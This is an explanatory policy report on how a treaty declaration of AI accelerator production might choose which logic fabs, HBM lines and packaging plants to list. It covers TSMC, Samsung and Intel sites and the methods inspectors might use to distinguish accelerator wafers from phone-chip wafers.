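# Which chip fabs, memory lines and packaging plants an AI production declaration would cover

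## Choosing the rule that puts a site on the list

A production declaration is a formal report of the sites that make a controlled item, and its drafters first need a rule for which sites to include. Under a capability rule, the declarant (the state or company that owes the report) names every site able to make the item, whatever it currently makes. Under an output rule, the declarant names only the sites that do make it. Alternatively, the parties can agree on a list of particular plants and revise it from time to time. The item here is the AI accelerator, a data-centre chip package with one or more large logic dies (processor chips cut from a silicon wafer) and, usually, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is vertically stacked DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, placed beside the processor. Logic fabs print the processor chips on wafers, memory companies make and stack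 the HBM, and packaging plants join the two.

As of late 2026 no agreement required such a declaration for AI accelerators, so governments had yet to make this choice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that comes close in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". This wording combines an output rule with a capability rule, but the draft leaves the precise definition of such a facility to a future annex, which would have to define "potentially producing".

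### Who decides, and how each rule fails

A capability rule gives most of the power to the people who write the technical definition, because the declarant's engineers only have to compare the plant with the text. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, and the United States and China, as founding members of its Executive Council, can each veto them. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body may immediately change some limits, such as the size of chip cluster that parties must declare, but not the definition of a production facility. A new way of making accelerators could therefore stay outside the rule until both governments agreed to include it. Drafters could also define capability by equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines a hypothetical duty to notify an international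 organisation of AI chips and of "the machines that make them". Machines are easier to count than capabilities, but many of them also make chips for phones.

A capability rule misses whatever its definition does not describe. Most accelerators, for example, go through CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a process in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins logic dies and HBM with very dense wiring. In September 2026 the market research firm TrendForce expected CoWoS to remain the mainstream choice until at least 2028. It also expected that Google might adopt a rival Intel process, EMIB-T, in 2027, and reported that Amazon's cloud arm was testing it, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片封裝面積持續放大 集邦：台積電CoWoS-L主流地位延續至2028年*. A definition that named CoWoS would therefore start to miss some AI chip packaging within a year or so. Drafters can avoid this by describing the function, the dense joining of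 logic and HBM in one package, but that wording would still miss a design Qualcomm is developing. It puts the computing die underneath stacked low-power DRAM, with no HBM and no large silicon interposer (the wiring layer on which logic and memory normally sit). First samples are due in mid-2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *Counterpoint 指出未來五年 AI 伺服器晶片逾1.3億顆 營收近2兆美元*.

The simplest way to game a capability rule is to make sure no single site can make the item. The owner can leave out a tool, or put the last step in another building under another company's name. A declarant can also name every plant that could conceivably qualify, so that inspectors visit the wrong ones.

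Under an output rule, the declarant first decides whether a plant belongs on the list, because only the plant's operator knows what ran on its lines last month. The rule misses idle lines and lines that could switch to AI production. The notes to a related treaty text, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, consider the extreme case of a ban on all new AI chips. Parties would still need to monitor the plants to check that they had closed or were making only other chips, but a pure output rule would give them an empty list.

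The obvious way to cheat is to record an accelerator die as a graphics or networking chip. Opinions differ on how easily an inspector would notice. According to the notes just mentioned, current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and others, and for data centres they avoid the problem by measuring a cluster's total computing capacity. This method doesn't work for a factory, which has no cluster to measure. The most visible mark of an accelerator, its HBM, is also missing when a wafer leaves the logic fab, the stage where confusion with other chips is most likely. The HBM is joined to the die only at packaging, weeks later.

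Inspectors would still have some ways to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors examining a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to confirm that they contain required hardware features. Sampling would also help show what a line was making. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify claims, including those about chip production. Inspectors would miss a plant that makes accelerators between two visits unless somebody talked or the records showed it.

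With a named list, the parties negotiate which plants are covered, so they do not have to argue about whether a plant meets a definition. Arms control treaties have used similar lists. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that its signatories had to scrap, and under a classified agreement that accompanied the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their sites. However, the list omits every plant that opened after the last round of talks and every plant that one side never knew about. If additions need consensus, as the Executive Council's decisions do in the 2025 draft, a party can keep a new plant off the list by withholding its consent. A company can also move a line into a new building next to the listed one.

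The declaration also needs a rule for removing sites from the list. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring ends when a plant closes or converts to other work, provided that the technical body has overseen the change and found it satisfactory. This provision would suit any of the three rules, but it matters most for an output rule, because otherwise a plant's operator could get it off the list by stopping production for one reporting period.

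### How much of each stage serves AI

The drawbacks of a capability rule depend on what else the capable sites make. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that in 2025 the four largest US accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic, meaning processor chips made on the newest manufacturing processes, here the 3- to 5-nanometre ones. It estimated how many chips each designer had sold, mostly from company revenue and analyst reports, and added chips and parts in stock for Nvidia and AMD. It then used die size, the share of dies that work and the memory in each package to convert those chips into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and dollars' worth of HBM. Finally, it divided these totals by estimated world supply from a slightly earlier period, because plants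 make the components weeks before the finished chip ships.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) gives different figures: roughly 80 to 85% of CoWoS supply and about 11% of leading-edge logic. The CoWoS estimates seem to differ mainly because they cover different periods. The explorer works by quarter, and its methodology puts the four designers' share at 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. The share then fell to 83%, 86% and 84% as TSMC added capacity, and the 80 to 85% range describes this later period. The earlier estimate uses a single year-long window shifted back about eight weeks, so it includes the end of 2024, when the four took almost all the supply, and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was largest. The explorer also accounts for unsold stock in more detail, including chips that could not be sold because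 of export controls, so the two estimates also count demand differently.

For all of 2025, the explorer's methodology gives about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of leading-edge logic. Epoch's figures for logic differ slightly between pages. The May announcement gives about 11% for 2024 and 2025, whereas the methodology gives about 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025. The assumed delay between finishing a logic wafer and shipping the chip is also different, at 16 weeks in the earlier estimate and 10 in the methodology. These differences don't change the order of magnitude, but a drafter should quote one series rather than average the two.

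All these figures are estimates from a model. Chip companies do not report sales by accelerator. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimated it by drawing a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. Outside estimates are mostly close to Epoch's, though not all are. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of 2025 HBM spending at 68%, against Epoch's 69%. JP Morgan's figure for the packaging wafers used for Google's chips was nearly a fifth higher than Epoch's, perhaps because it included other customers of Google's partner Broadcom. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals than in any single quarter.

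The shares cover only four US companies. Use by Huawei, Cambricon, Microsoft, Meta and others falls into a remainder, along with unused capacity and error. For HBM, some of that remainder is also AI production, so the true AI share is probably higher than the four-company figure. For CoWoS, the remainder is more varied. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* reported in July 2026 that Nvidia also uses the process for its Vera CPU and for network switch chips, and Epoch's supply figure covers only TSMC's lines. Most importantly, these are shares of world output, so they don't show how much of a particular fab's work is for AI, and one fab may run accelerators on many of its lines while an equally capable fab runs none.

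Even with those reservations, the contrast is large enough to guide the choice. At HBM and advanced packaging plants, a capability rule would cover little non-AI production, because a site that can do the work is very probably doing it for AI. At leading-edge logic fabs, roughly nine-tenths of production in 2025 went to phones, PCs, networking equipment and other uses, and the same rule would cover all of it. The list would stay short because few such fabs exist, but inspectors would spend much of their time around the confidential products of companies that make no accelerators.

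An output rule at the logic fabs has the opposite defect, because it misses capacity that could be switched to accelerators. If the four designers' entire demand took about a tenth of leading-edge wafers, then switching another tenth away from phone chips would have roughly doubled the supply of accelerator dies. The extra dies would have been of little use in 2025 without more HBM and packaging, which were scarcer. This is a good reason to apply the strict capability rule to HBM and packaging and a lighter rule to logic fabs. For example, the list could name every capable fab but require detailed reports only for the lines that run accelerator wafers. This arrangement would need to be reviewed if designs without HBM succeed, or as accelerators take up more of the 3-nanometre output.

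### Five test cases

The rules give different answers for real kinds of plant, and the hard cases mostly turn on what the drafters count as "the item".

| Site | Capability rule | Output rule | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre logic fab | On, even if it prints only phone chips | On while it prints accelerator dies | Easy to name |
| Older fab making interposers | On only if the definition covers interposers | On if its interposers go into accelerators | On if the parties know the supplier |
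| DRAM fab unable to make the connections for stacking | Off, if the test is finished HBM | On only if the rule follows its dies into HBM stacks | Off unless the parties look upstream |
| Contract packaging line | On if it can join logic and HBM | On from its first accelerator work | Off until the next revision |
| Server assembler | Off | Off | On only by special decision |

The logic fab is the clearest case of the five. A capability rule keeps it on the list no matter who its customers are, while an output rule could add or remove it as its orders change.

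The older fab that makes interposers is harder to cover. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis* describes the standard version of CoWoS, in which the packager grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, adds solder bumps, cuts the wafer into separate packages and mounts each on a substrate. The interposer mainly carries wiring, so an older fab can make it, and a rule for leading-edge logic would miss a supplier the package depends on. A capability rule broad enough to include that fab would also cover many older fabs with no connection to AI. An output rule fits better, and the packaging plant can serve as a check because its operator knows where the interposers come from. The wording should not assume that every package has one large interposer, because newer versions of CoWoS use small embedded silicon bridges and Intel's EMIB doesn't use a large interposer.

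A DRAM fab without equipment for through-silicon vias (TSVs, the vertical connections that make stacking possible) cannot finish HBM by itself, so a capability rule that requires a finished stack leaves it off the list. But if its owner can send wafers to a second plant for the vias and the stacking, the undeclared fab still supplies the memory cells, which is the split-site evasion described above. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists "fabrication of high-bandwidth memory" as a single activity, so it does not settle whether such a fab must be declared.

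For OSATs, companies that package and test chips for others, the declaration should list individual lines. One building may hold many ordinary packaging lines and a single line able to join logic with HBM, and only that line belongs in the declaration. A named list also goes out of date fastest for these companies. In July 2026 华尔街见闻 described ASE of Taiwan as offering competing alternatives to CoWoS and JCET of China as working to catch up, so accelerator work could reach a new line well before the parties next met.

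A server assembler installs finished accelerators but cannot make them. The 2025 draft nevertheless includes assembly among the activities to monitor, and *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* mentions server assembly specifically. The reason to monitor an assembler is that finished chips can go missing there, and tracking them requires serial numbers and shipping records. A declaration of production sites can leave assemblers out unless the parties define the controlled item as the server.

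## Leading-edge logic fabs of TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Three companies outside China make logic chips of the 5-nanometre class or newer in volume: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC is by far the largest. Epoch AI assumes it holds about 90% of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below (range 85 to 95%), although the analysts' figures behind that assumption may also include 7-nanometre lines. Most entries on a list of logic fabs would therefore be TSMC's, and the drafters would have to decide how to count its fabs before anyone could judge whether the list was complete.

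They would also have to say what the "5-nanometre class" includes, because process names are trade names, not measurements. TSMC sells a 4-nanometre process, N4, which it describes in its 2025 annual report as an enhanced version of its 5-nanometre process, N5. Its 3-nanometre family is N3 and its 2-nanometre family is N2, with A16 and A14 to follow. Intel's processes are, in order, Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A. An annex that lists processes by name, and adds each new one when its owner announces it, would cause fewer disputes than a number in nanometres.

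### Counting one campus

TSMC's main site for N5 and N3 is in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. TSMC calls it Fab 18, but its address list has a Fab 18A and a Fab 18B at the same street address. Fab 18 has eight phases, four for N5 and four for N3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). A phase is a stage of construction with its own production space and tools, roughly what another company would call a fab. So Tainan has one leading-edge site if the parties count campuses, two if they count TSMC's lettered fabs and eight if they count phases.

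The phase and campus counts also grow at different speeds. TSMC announced a new N3 fab for its Tainan cluster in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), with volume production in the first half of 2027. In October it added another for the first half of 2028, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026). If both become phases of Fab 18, the phase count rises to ten while the campus count stays at one. A declaration by campus would then need no amendment, even though capacity might have grown by a quarter. If the parties instead drew the campus boundary around everything TSMC owns in the area, the count would still be one, but inspectors would gain access to older fabs and several packaging plants.

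TSMC's public totals mix these units. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) quotes a senior vice president who expected five 2-nanometre fabs to ramp up in 2026. Those five are phases of two fabs, Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung. In 2025 TSMC spoke of "nine new fabs" a year, one of them a packaging plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025* (2025). TSMC names six "GIGAFAB" facilities on its website but counts only four in its 2025 annual report. The missing two are probably Fabs 20 and 22, which are the newest on the website's list and the ones another party would most want to see declared.

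In October 2026 TSMC had four campuses making or ramping up chips of this class, with up to 14 phases between them. A government that had read about a dozen or more fabs in the press might suspect concealment if the declaration listed only the four campuses. The simplest remedy is to declare each campus once, attach the inspectors' right of access to the campus, and list its phases underneath with the process and status of each.

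Phase entries would go out of date quickly, though. TSMC runs its large fabs through one central manufacturing system with common recipes and tool settings. Tom's Hardware expects this to make it easier to move a product between fabs, with less requalification by the customer. An annual declaration could therefore name the wrong phase for most of the year. The parties would need prompt notice when a phase changes its process, and records that track a product across the whole campus.

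### The list in October 2026

TSMC's own statements give the locations, the processes and most of the dates, but the breakdown by phase comes largely from the trade press. On its April call, TSMC said only that N2 was ramping in "multiple phases" at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware gives the phase numbers in its coverage of TSMC's 2026 technology symposium. TrendForce (2026) cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times that civil works were under way for phases 3 and 4 of Fab 20.

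Capacity figures are weaker still. TrendForce repeats a forecast of 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month for Fab 20. Tom's Hardware estimates that all N2 production will reach about 90,000 a month by the end of 2026. It starts from press reports of about 60,000 for N3 in its first year and adds 45%, the margin by which TSMC expects N2 to exceed that. If both estimates are roughly right, most N2 wafers come from Kaohsiung. That would fit Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025), which reported that early production was centred at Fab 22 there.

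Sources disagree about the progress of TSMC's second fab at Kumamoto, Japan. Tom's Hardware lists construction as stalled, but in October 2026 TSMC's chief executive said work was on schedule for production in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). The company's statement is later and more specific, but TSMC has an interest in appearing to be on schedule. Satellite images or a site visit would settle the matter.

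The evidence on Samsung's Korean campuses is older. Samsung said in 2020 that it would begin 5-nanometre production at Hwaseong and was building a line for 5 nanometres and below at Pyeongtaek. In 2022 it announced that 3-nanometre production had started at Hwaseong. These statements show that both campuses belong on a capability list, but not which lines run today. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021, with production planned for 2024, and later moved the date to 2025. In late 2025 Samsung said operations would start in 2026.

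Intel announced volume production of its Intel 4 process at Leixlip, Ireland, in September 2023. Its newest process, 18A, went into mass production in Arizona in October 2025, according to a news story reposted in SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Intel develops its processes at Hillsboro, Oregon, where it also made the early 18A wafers.

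| Site | Process | Status, October 2026 | AI accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | N5 and N3 families | Producing; more N3 fabs due in 2027 and 2028 | Nvidia B200 and B300; 3-nanometre accelerators (inferred) | TSMC for process and 2027 date; press for phases and 2028 date |
| TSMC Fab 20, Hsinchu | N2, A16 | Phases 1–2 ramping; phases 3–4 in civil works in February | 2-nanometre accelerators (possible) | Company for the ramp; press for phases |
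| TSMC Fab 22, Kaohsiung | N2, A16 | Phase 1 ramping; phases 2–3 due to ramp in the second half of 2026 | 2-nanometre accelerators (possible) | Company for the ramp; press for phases |
| TSMC Fab 21, Phoenix | N4; later N3, N2, A16 | Phase 1 producing; phase 2 receiving tools; phases 3–4 under construction | Nvidia Blackwell | Company; press for phase 4 |
| TSMC Fab 23 phase 2, Kumamoto | N3 | Under construction for 2028; progress disputed | None yet | Company, contradicted by press |
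| TSMC Fab 25, Taichung | A14 and successors | Under construction | None yet | Tom's Hardware |
| Samsung Hwaseong | 5 to 3 nanometres | Producing, on older statements | Rebellions (possible) | Company, 2020 and 2022 |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek | 5 nanometres and newer | Producing, on older plans | Rebellions (possible) | Company, 2020 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2 nanometres planned | Start planned for 2026; needs confirmation | Tesla AI6 planned | Company plans; Congressional Research Service for delays |
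| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A | Producing | None confirmed | SemiWiki |
| Intel Hillsboro, Oregon | Intel 4 to 18A | Development and small volumes | None confirmed | Company, 2025 |
| Intel Fab 34, Leixlip | Intel 4, Intel 3 | Producing, on older statements | None confirmed | Company, 2023 |
| Intel Ohio | Leading edge planned | Under construction; start expected around 2030 | None yet | Company, 2025 |

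TSMC's first Kumamoto fab and its Dresden plant are not on the list because their processes are too old. Entries marked "inferred" or "possible" in the accelerator column are based on matching each chip's process to the fabs that run it.

### Which accelerators come from which fab

Chip companies rarely name the fab that makes a product. Nvidia and TSMC made an exception in October 2025, when they announced the first Nvidia Blackwell wafer made in Phoenix. For most other accelerators, outsiders can only infer the possible fabs from the manufacturing process used.

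The leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 3-nanometre or 5-nanometre dies through the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC markets the process for Nvidia's main Blackwell products, the B200 and B300, as 4-nanometre, but it belongs to the N5 family. At the end of 2024, only two TSMC fabs made chips of this family in volume, Fab 18 in Tainan and the first phase in Phoenix. Blackwell dies must therefore come from these two fabs, and Tainan very probably makes more of them because it has four N5 phases and Phoenix has one.

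The case is stronger for N3, because Fab 18 was the only fab producing it in volume at the end of 2024 and the next N3 fabs don't start until 2027. Any TSMC accelerator on N3 in 2026 should therefore come from Fab 18 in Tainan. That includes Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which trade reports say uses a 3-nanometre process. By Epoch AI's median estimate, TSMC produced about 400,000 N3 wafers and 576,000 N5-family wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Most of them presumably came from Fab 18's single site, which makes it the most important entry on the list.

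The first accelerators are also moving to N2. AMD said in January 2026 that its MI455X would combine 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre dies. N2 is ramping only in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so the 2-nanometre dies can only come from there, and this one product may put two campuses into the accelerator chain. TSMC's annual report also links its 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes to "the newest AI accelerators" in 2025. This is weak evidence that any 2-nanometre accelerator shipped that year, because the same phrase covers flagship phone chips and N2 entered volume production only in the fourth quarter.

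Samsung and Intel play a smaller part. The South Korean start-up Rebellions uses Samsung's 4-nanometre process for its Rebel accelerator, so at least one Samsung campus probably belongs on the list even under an output rule. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that Samsung's Taylor fab would make Tesla's AI6, a chip meant partly for cars and robots, which may or may not fit the treaty's definition of an accelerator. Intel used TSMC to make its Gaudi 3 accelerator, but Intel's own fabs would still appear on a capability list because its 18A process is advanced enough to make accelerators.

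### Why a fab joins or leaves the list

Under the lighter rule suggested earlier for logic fabs, the list of capable fabs would change slowly, but the lines that require detailed reports could change whenever a customer moved to a new chip generation. TSMC would have to file detailed reports on Phoenix phase 1 while it makes Blackwell, but might no longer have to once orders moved to N3 and the line switched to phone or PC chips. The requirement would then apply to Tainan, or later to Phoenix phase 2, even though no fab had opened or closed.

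TSMC's revenue shifts quickly toward newer processes. In the first quarter of 2026, N5 brought in 36% of its wafer revenue and N3 25%. By the third quarter, N5's share had fallen to 28%, while N3's had risen to 33% and N2's had reached 8%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). But total revenue grew by about 30% between those quarters, so sales of N5 wafers probably stayed level in dollars. The older lines are still busy, and a declaration that dropped them as soon as a newer process appeared would leave out a great deal of accelerator capacity.

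Some lines change process without new construction. TSMC is converting N5 tools in Tainan to N3, which can reuse 85 to 90% of N5 tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Both processes are above the threshold, so the site entry would stay the same, but the phase entry would become wrong.

Other changes could bring in sites that the threshold now excludes. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) mentions "flexible capacity support" among the company's 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes but does not explain how this works. If a 7-nanometre fab performs some steps on an N5 or N3 wafer, it handles accelerator dies without being a 5-nanometre fab. Drafters could cover this by including any site that performs even some of the processing on a listed type of wafer. TSMC also plans to wind down two of its oldest fabs, Fab 2 and Fab 5, and use the space to support leading-edge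 work, so these sites could become relevant even though nobody would inspect them today.

TSMC first planned its second Kumamoto fab for 7-nanometre-class chips and then changed the plan to N3. That change alone would have put the fab on the list. A plan could as easily change the other way, which is a reason not to base a future site's status on its announced process.

Announced start dates are no more reliable. TSMC planned to start its second Arizona fab in 2026, then delayed it by at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. By October 2026 the company expected production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also postponed its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, but began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024. If the duty to declare began on a company's announced start date, inspectors would sometimes arrive a year early and sometimes find the line already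 running. The arrival of the first lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, would be a better trigger, because inspectors can see it and it comes months before the first saleable wafer.

A list organised by company can also miss a plant that one firm owns and another runs. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant in Texas, and TSMC's chief executive insisted that the company would have to operate any such fab. The talks may not lead to a deal, but the declaration should name each plant's operator as well as its owner.

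### Development fabs

A development fab makes working chips while getting a new process ready to produce reliable ones. During risk production, which comes before volume production, customers accept wafers from a process that has not yet passed all its qualification tests. TSMC plans risk production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A rule that covered only volume production would miss perhaps a year of wafers from the world's newest process.

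TSMC keeps development and production close together. It gives its newest process priority for land in Taiwan because early production needs close contact with its researchers, and Fab 20 stands beside its global R&D centre. Its annual report describes both centralised research and research inside individual fabs. It would therefore be hard to exempt a building in Hsinchu as a "research facility", since the same campus develops a process, runs its first customer wafers and then produces in volume. Intel separates development from production more clearly, with development in Oregon and the main 18A production in Arizona, but Oregon's early wafers were also real products.

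A development line's output would be small compared with TSMC's, but it could still include a large number of accelerators for a party that had promised to make none. Epoch AI counts dozens of usable accelerator dies on each wafer. If a line started 500 accelerator wafers a month and each yielded 30 good dies, it would make 15,000 dies a month, enough for 7,500 packages of a two-die design such as Nvidia's B200.

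It is probably fairest to list every development fab that can run a 5-nanometre-class process but require less reporting from it. The operator could report only total wafer starts each quarter and keep its experiments confidential. Full reporting would apply if the line reached an agreed number of wafer starts or ran an accelerator design for a customer. The threshold should apply to all of a company's development lines combined, because otherwise an operator could split the work among several buildings to keep each one under the limit.

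## Separating AI chips from phone and PC chips in the same fab

The reporting threshold for development fabs, like the lighter rule for logic fabs, works only if someone can tell an accelerator wafer from a phone wafer. TSMC makes both side by side at its most important site. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the main users of the N3 process: Apple for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for phone chips, Intel for PC processors, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD for accelerators.

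### How a mixed fab runs

A logic fab groups its machines by type, such as lithography, etching and deposition, rather than arranging them in an assembly line for one product. Each wafer returns to the same groups many times over roughly three months as the fab builds up the chips layer by layer. A lithography scanner may print one layer of a phone processor and, minutes later, one layer of an AI accelerator.

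Wafers move between machines in lots of up to 25, in sealed carriers on an overhead rail system. The wafers in a lot normally all carry the same product, and the set of photomasks determines which one. A photomask is a plate that holds the pattern the scanner prints on the wafer for one layer. A 5-nanometre-class design needs dozens of masks, which together cost millions of dollars and are useless for any other design. To switch capacity from phone chips to accelerators on the same process, the fab loads different masks and recipes. It does not have to install new equipment, so an inspector who looked only at the equipment would notice no change.

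A fab's manufacturing execution system, the software that directs lots through the factory, records each lot's product code and planned route. At every step it adds the machine, recipe, mask, time and number of surviving wafers. It also records when engineers split a lot, merge two lots or scrap wafers. Fabs keep these histories to trace defects, so an inspector would not need a new kind of record.

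The histories are useful evidence mainly because other records have to match them. The scanner keeps its own log of masks and exposures, the mask store logs each withdrawal, and the accounts department invoices the customer. An operator who wanted to hide a wafer lot would have to alter all of these consistently. But none of these records shows what a chip is for. The product code is only a label, and the designer knows the chip's purpose better than the fab does.

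### Four ways to declare

Published proposals don't settle what the operator of a mixed fab should declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would track every AI chip from fabrication onwards and halt production at any fab where tracking is impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to check that a fab makes only authorised designs, or no more than a maximum number of chips. Both approaches need a rule for which wafers count. The operator could declare the whole fab, lines dedicated to AI chips, products identified by mask set, or finished wafers as they leave the fab.

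| Unit declared | What the inspector sees | Secrets at risk | How AI wafers could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fab | Buildings, machines, total wafer starts | Capacity; other customers' products if inspectors go inside | They disappear into the total |
| Dedicated lines | Lots entering and leaving a marked group of machines | AI customers' volumes and yields | The operator runs them on unmarked machines |
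| Mask sets | A register of products, with mask use and lot histories | Product plans and volumes; layouts if inspectors check them | The operator registers an accelerator as another chip |
| Exit count | Carriers, wafer numbers and samples | Shipments by customer | The operator relabels a carrier or records good wafers as scrap |

A declaration covering the whole fab is the easiest kind to check from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that inspectors could estimate an upper limit on a plant's output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. In a mixed fab, that limit would reveal little about accelerator output, because the same machines could be making phone or PC chips. It would still help inspectors spot a plant whose declared capacity was far too low.

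Dedicated lines would make accelerator wafers easy to follow, but the operator would have to reserve machines of every type to create them. Reserved machines stand idle when AI orders fall, and AI lots wait when one of those machines breaks down. TSMC has little spare capacity to absorb this lost production. Chiam and colleagues expect its N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. The boundaries of the dedicated lines would also move as TSMC converts N5 tools to N3.

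A mask-set register fits the way a fab already works. The operator would list each set with its process, die size and declared use, and inspectors would compare the list with the scanner logs. If the logs showed an unregistered mask, inspectors could establish a violation without judging what the chip does. To protect the design, the operator could deposit a cryptographic hash of the layout file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator could then open the file itself only after a challenge. The hash does not prove that the physical masks match the file, so inspectors would also need to check some dies, much as Scher and Thiergart propose testing a few randomly selected chips against the intended design.

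The register's main weakness is the declared use. A designer can sell the same die on a gaming card and a data-centre card, so an accurate entry may cover both uses. One mask can also hold several designs, a common way to share the cost of prototypes, so an accelerator die could sit next to a harmless one. The register should therefore list every design on a mask and have a separate category for "graphics, possibly AI".

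Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for exit counts. The treaty let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants and weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Wafers are much harder to control this way because one person can carry a full lot, and an accelerator wafer weighs the same as a phone wafer. Some wafers also leave before they are finished, because TSMC is shifting some N3 process layers to other fabs to free up capacity, according to Chiam and colleagues. Inspectors would have to track lot numbers between fabs to avoid counting some wafers twice and missing others.

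The exit count works best as a check on the register. For each mask set, the number of wafers started should equal the total shipped, scrapped and still in the fab. Inspectors should watch the destruction of scrap from large-die products, because otherwise the easiest way to hide good wafers is to record them as scrap. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. That seems reasonable for counting wafers, but identifying the chips on them is harder.

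### What a wafer reveals before packaging

Finished AI chips are "easily differentiated" by their HBM and matrix circuits, as Scher and colleagues claim. A packaged Nvidia B200, with HBM stacks around two very large dies, is easy to tell from a phone processor. But in their notes on the same article, they also warn that it is difficult to judge a chip's function from its outward characteristics, which applies better to an unpackaged wafer.

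The wafer has no HBM on it, so an inspector can't use HBM to identify AI chips there. The matrix circuits are present, but phone processors also have them, for tasks such as speech recognition and photo editing. The draft's definition of an AI chip includes NPUs, the neural processing units that phone processors contain as one block among many. An inspector would have to judge how much of the die these circuits occupy, which is a matter of degree.

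Die size is a better quick test. A standard scanner field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and each B200 die nearly fills it at about 800. A typical high-end phone processor covers about 100. A wafer has room for about 65 of the large dies or 640 of the small ones, by a standard formula given below. An inspector could see the difference with an ordinary camera and would learn almost nothing about the circuits. The test would reliably separate today's largest accelerator dies from phone chips, but not from large graphics, server or network dies. Nvidia's Vera processor and its newest network switches also use N3, so false alarms would be routine.

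Layout can settle many of those cases. An accelerator die usually has large areas of repeated computing blocks, with interface circuits for HBM along its edges. These circuits are on the die long before the memory is attached. A phone processor has a more varied layout, with separate blocks for the camera, display and often the modem. On a finished wafer, however, the upper wiring covers most of the layout. To see it, the inspector would need the design file, a laboratory that can strip layers from a sample die, or a wafer taken midway through production. All of these expose the designer's work, so the parties might prefer a trusted laboratory that reports only whether the die matches its declared category.

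A size test would miss AI chips built from small chiplets, which are dies that each do part of a chip's work and connect to others in the package. AMD's MI455X, for example, combines N2 and N3 dies. A designer could divide the B200's two dies, which total 1,600 square millimetres, into sixteen chiplets, each the size of a phone processor. The HBM interface could go on a separate die, perhaps made in another fab, so inspectors couldn't use it to identify the compute wafers either. They could probably still identify the compute chiplets by their layout, since a phone has no use for a die made up almost entirely of matrix circuits and links to neighbouring dies. But they would then need to check the layouts of small dies too, including those of companies that make no accelerators.

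WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes how hard it is for fabs to determine the correct class of their chips under US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this difficulty in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that took effect in January 2025. When a fab or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip that the rule covers, the US government presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip.

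An exporter can overcome the presumption if the chip comes from an approved or authorised designer. Otherwise, a fab that packages the chip outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China can attest that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can also verify the count. Packages without HBM have higher limits, 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The count covers the whole package, so dividing a processor into chiplets does not get it under the limit.

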